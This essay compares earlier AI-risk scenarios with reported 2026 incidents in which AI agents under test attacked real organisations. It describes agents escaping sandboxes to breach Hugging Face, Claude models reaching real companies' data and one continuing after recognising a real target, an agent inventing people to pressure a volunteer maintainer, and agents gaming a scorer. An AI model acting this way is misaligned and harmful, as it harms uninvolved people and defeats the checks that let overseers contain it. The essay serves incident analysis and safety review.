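In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within a few weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported that agents had acted against real organisations or people during tests. These cases give scenario writers a rare chance to compare what they imagined with what happened.

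### What counts as a match

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how easy an outcome was to foresee once it is known. Someone who knows that agents escaped from a test can search years of writing about AI and find a sentence that seems to describe the escape. If an employee had stolen a model instead, a similar search would probably have turned up a warning about theft.

It helps to decide what counts as a match before looking at any texts. An earlier text should count only if it is dated before the event, has not changed since, and is specific enough to exclude many possible events. "AI will make cyberattacks worse" is too vague. The story of the agent and the open gateway can't count because it came after the breaches it resembles. Neither can the escaping swarm in the crisis scenarios that AI companies were reported to be using in October 2026.

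A scenario can be right about the harm but wrong about the route to it or the institutional failure, so each needs to be judged separately. A single grade for pace, like the one for *AI 2027*, doesn't show which of these a scenario got right. Predicted details that didn't happen count as misses. It also matters whether anyone acted on the warning, because even an accurate scenario can't protect people if it doesn't change what anyone does.

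### The Hugging Face breach

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says the breach happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use flaws in software. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no direct internet access, but let them install software from one internal service. From 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and by 13 July they had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

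*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

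The two organisations' accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI first said that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had got those answers. It didn't, so they gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. An earlier scenario in which agents steal the answers to a test would therefore closely match the incident as OpenAI first described it, but only partly match Wijk and colleagues' account.

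Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not investigate what happened during training in May, so the evidence about the earliest warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

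Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

The warnings had begun more than two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the same software service and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, dealt with the flaws it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.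 A day later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the leaders handling the July response did not know how significant the message board was.

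Hindsight probably makes the June alert look clearer than it was. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like intruders, so most alerts about them are false alarms. Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers, says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 reaches a real system, and a monitor flags 95% of those runs and 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, it would flag about 10 that reached a real system and 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alerts would be correct.

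That defence doesn't work for May, when a team saw agents using the internet without permission, or for 5 July, when responders found a compromised service that the agents relied on. By then, OpenAI needed someone to bring the two findings together and ask what the agents would try once the company had closed the known routes, rather than a scenario writer to imagine an escape.

Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. The company says the automatic review it offers in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it rechecked. But OpenAI already knew those runs were bad, so the result is weak evidence of how the review would have performed in July. A fairer test would mix those runs with thousands of harmless ones and count the false alarms.

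### When the test causes the harm

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

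Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 had kept going after recognising that its target was real.

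Irregular ran the test environment in all three incidents. OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models also attacked a real website during a test by Irregular, because a "misconfiguration" left the internet accessible. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model compromised an outside organisation in the same way. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes an Irregular spokesperson who called Meta's case the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. ITPro adds that Irregular lists Google as a customer, but this is not evidence that a Google model did anything similar.

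Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* shows how a sensible threat model led to one of these attacks. The company wanted to know whether an AI model could help a malicious employee reach a database, so it invented a firm and gave it a name that it believed no real firm used. In a handful of runs, models left the simulation and attacked the real website with that name, exposing a real organisation to data theft by an outsider.

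The companies agree that the internet should not have been accessible, but their accounts leave the cause unclear. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular says the issue came from one evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward points out that Irregular also explains the shared name in three ways: as an oversight, as something its check could not easily have found, and as a risk that arises when people register new names. Checking names again before each test would solve only the last of these problems.

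AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says the behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated.

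Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Such actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to other tests. The runs were not independent, because some agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible.

The three test environments failed in different ways:

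| Tester | Internet access | Route to real systems | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, apart from one internal service | Agents exploited a flaw in the service | 11 days |
| Irregular, for Anthropic | Open by mistake | Agents used the open connection | About three months for the earliest case |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Agents misused the permitted connection | Up to 3 days |

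A simple connection check before each run might have prevented the breaches at Irregular, but not the one at OpenAI, where the direct connection was already closed. Monitoring each run live could have limited the damage in all three. The testers had good reasons to make their exercises realistic, and the tests revealed dangerous behaviour. But the people who bore the risk had not agreed to take part, so the value of the findings can't by itself justify the risk to them.

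### Three earlier texts

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" game, from spring 2025, is set in a period that includes July 2026. In the game, as in the real attack, AI agents outside human control attacked computer systems, and nobody knew at first who was responsible. The game's agents also killed people and took over factories, which the real ones did not. The game specified that its agents didn't communicate, while the real attack depended on the real agents' message board.

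The game did better on the institutional problem. Its players wanted to shut down only the dangerous machines but didn't know which ones those were. OpenAI had the same difficulty on a small scale. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every use of the family of models behind the attack, but it then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building a tool to find and stop test runs by type. OpenAI gives the incident as its reason, so the tool isn't evidence that anyone had acted on the game.

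Meta's safety framework, which assessors scored in 2025, included a scenario in which an AI system breaks into a company network unaided. What happened at Hugging Face was close to this, although the exposed login details gave the agents a start. But Meta set the scenario's threshold at the skill of a professional hacker. The site in Irregular's test lacked common protections, and Irregular says most leading models could easily have exploited it. A company that waited for a model to reach Meta's threshold would have had no warning of that breach.

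OpenAI issued its own warning in December 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company expected its coming models to be much better at hacking and to work alone for longer. Both expectations were right. Axios emphasised the danger that many more people would be able to carry out attacks, and OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan, available by the end of April 2026, also concentrated on outside attackers. But nobody ordered the July attack on Hugging Face. The harm came through a test that OpenAI ran as part of its preparation for criminals who might use its models.

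All three texts therefore described some aspect of the harm in advance, but none described a safety test as its source. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that red-teamers habitually picture a hostile person, which may partly explain the omission. RAND's game came closest to describing the institutional failure, but it placed the problem in a cabinet meeting rather than in a company where one team did not learn what another had discovered.

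People also knew about parts of the danger but did not guard against them well enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls that a decade earlier the company had described "reward hacking", in which an AI system finds an unintended way to score well. Its example was a boat in a racing game that kept circling to collect targets and never finished the race. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI gave this account after the event, so publishing the original, dated assessment would make it stronger evidence of foresight.

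### What the organisations changed

OpenAI stopped running the research model and the models derived from it. It is cutting outbound connections, adding a second, independent layer of network controls, and using AI to monitor the agents' written reasoning. It also plans to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, including who may enable internet access and when a test must stop.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on contractors. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of agents' actions and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and will check that every task can be solved by the intended route. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation.

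These measures fit the failures, but announcing them doesn't show that they work. The Record quotes Woodward's complaint that Irregular's post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and set no standard outsiders could use to check them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether a developer's planned measures would reliably deal with the root causes. Investigators could also repeat the July test with a harmless decoy outside the network and see whether anyone stops the agents before they reach it.

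### Why these cases can't give a success rate

The success rate of a scenario method depends on how people count incidents. A method that had anticipated only the Hugging Face breach would have a success rate of 1 in 3, or 33%, if people count one incident for each of the three testers. The rate falls to 1 in 7, or 14%, if they count the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's three incidents, the OpenAI and Meta cases at Irregular, and AISI's 19 actions as one incident. Counting each of those 19 actions separately lowers the rate to 1 in 25, or 4%.

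The incidents are also a biased sample. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look for them, and other developers may have similar cases in records they haven't searched. Scenarios that correctly described those undiscovered cases would look like false alarms. Any warning that prevented an incident would also have left nothing to count. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two companies' disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

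Even a complete list of incidents would leave out predicted harms that did not occur. Comparisons made after the events also tend to use texts chosen for their resemblance to them. The three texts here were chosen that way, which makes their authors look better at anticipating harms than a random sample of texts would.

### What a dated register would add

Public records of AI incidents already exist. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for example, is an entry in a monitor that logs events after they happen. A register of scenarios would do the same for harms that people imagine, with a fixed date on each entry. An invented entry might read:

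In a scenario registered on 1 March 2026, an agent in a hacking test attacks a real company that has the same name as its fictional target. The developer and the contractor each assume that the other has closed the internet connection. An event matches the scenario if the company or the tester confirms unauthorised access. The recommended precaution is to try to reach an outside server before every run. The scenario was sent to four developers and two contractors, with replies due by 1 April.

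The last two sentences would add the most, because if a breach followed, investigators could see who had received the warning, what they replied and whether they had carried out the check. At present investigators can find out only what each organisation chooses to disclose. Companies could use a private version for findings like the one OpenAI's team made in May. Their rules could require someone to answer every open entry about a suspended test before anyone restarts it.

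A public register of scenarios could help criminals, so its managers might publish only the date and a short description of each scenario until the danger had passed. Authors could also submit hundreds of scenarios and later advertise the few that came true. To counter this, the register would have to show each author's full record, including the misses, and let people with no stake in the result decide which scenarios matched real events.

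To test whether scenario methods help teams anticipate incidents, researchers could ask similar teams to submit the same number of warnings, some teams after a scenario workshop and others after an ordinary security review. They could then compare how many serious incidents each group anticipated and how many of its warnings led someone to take precautions.
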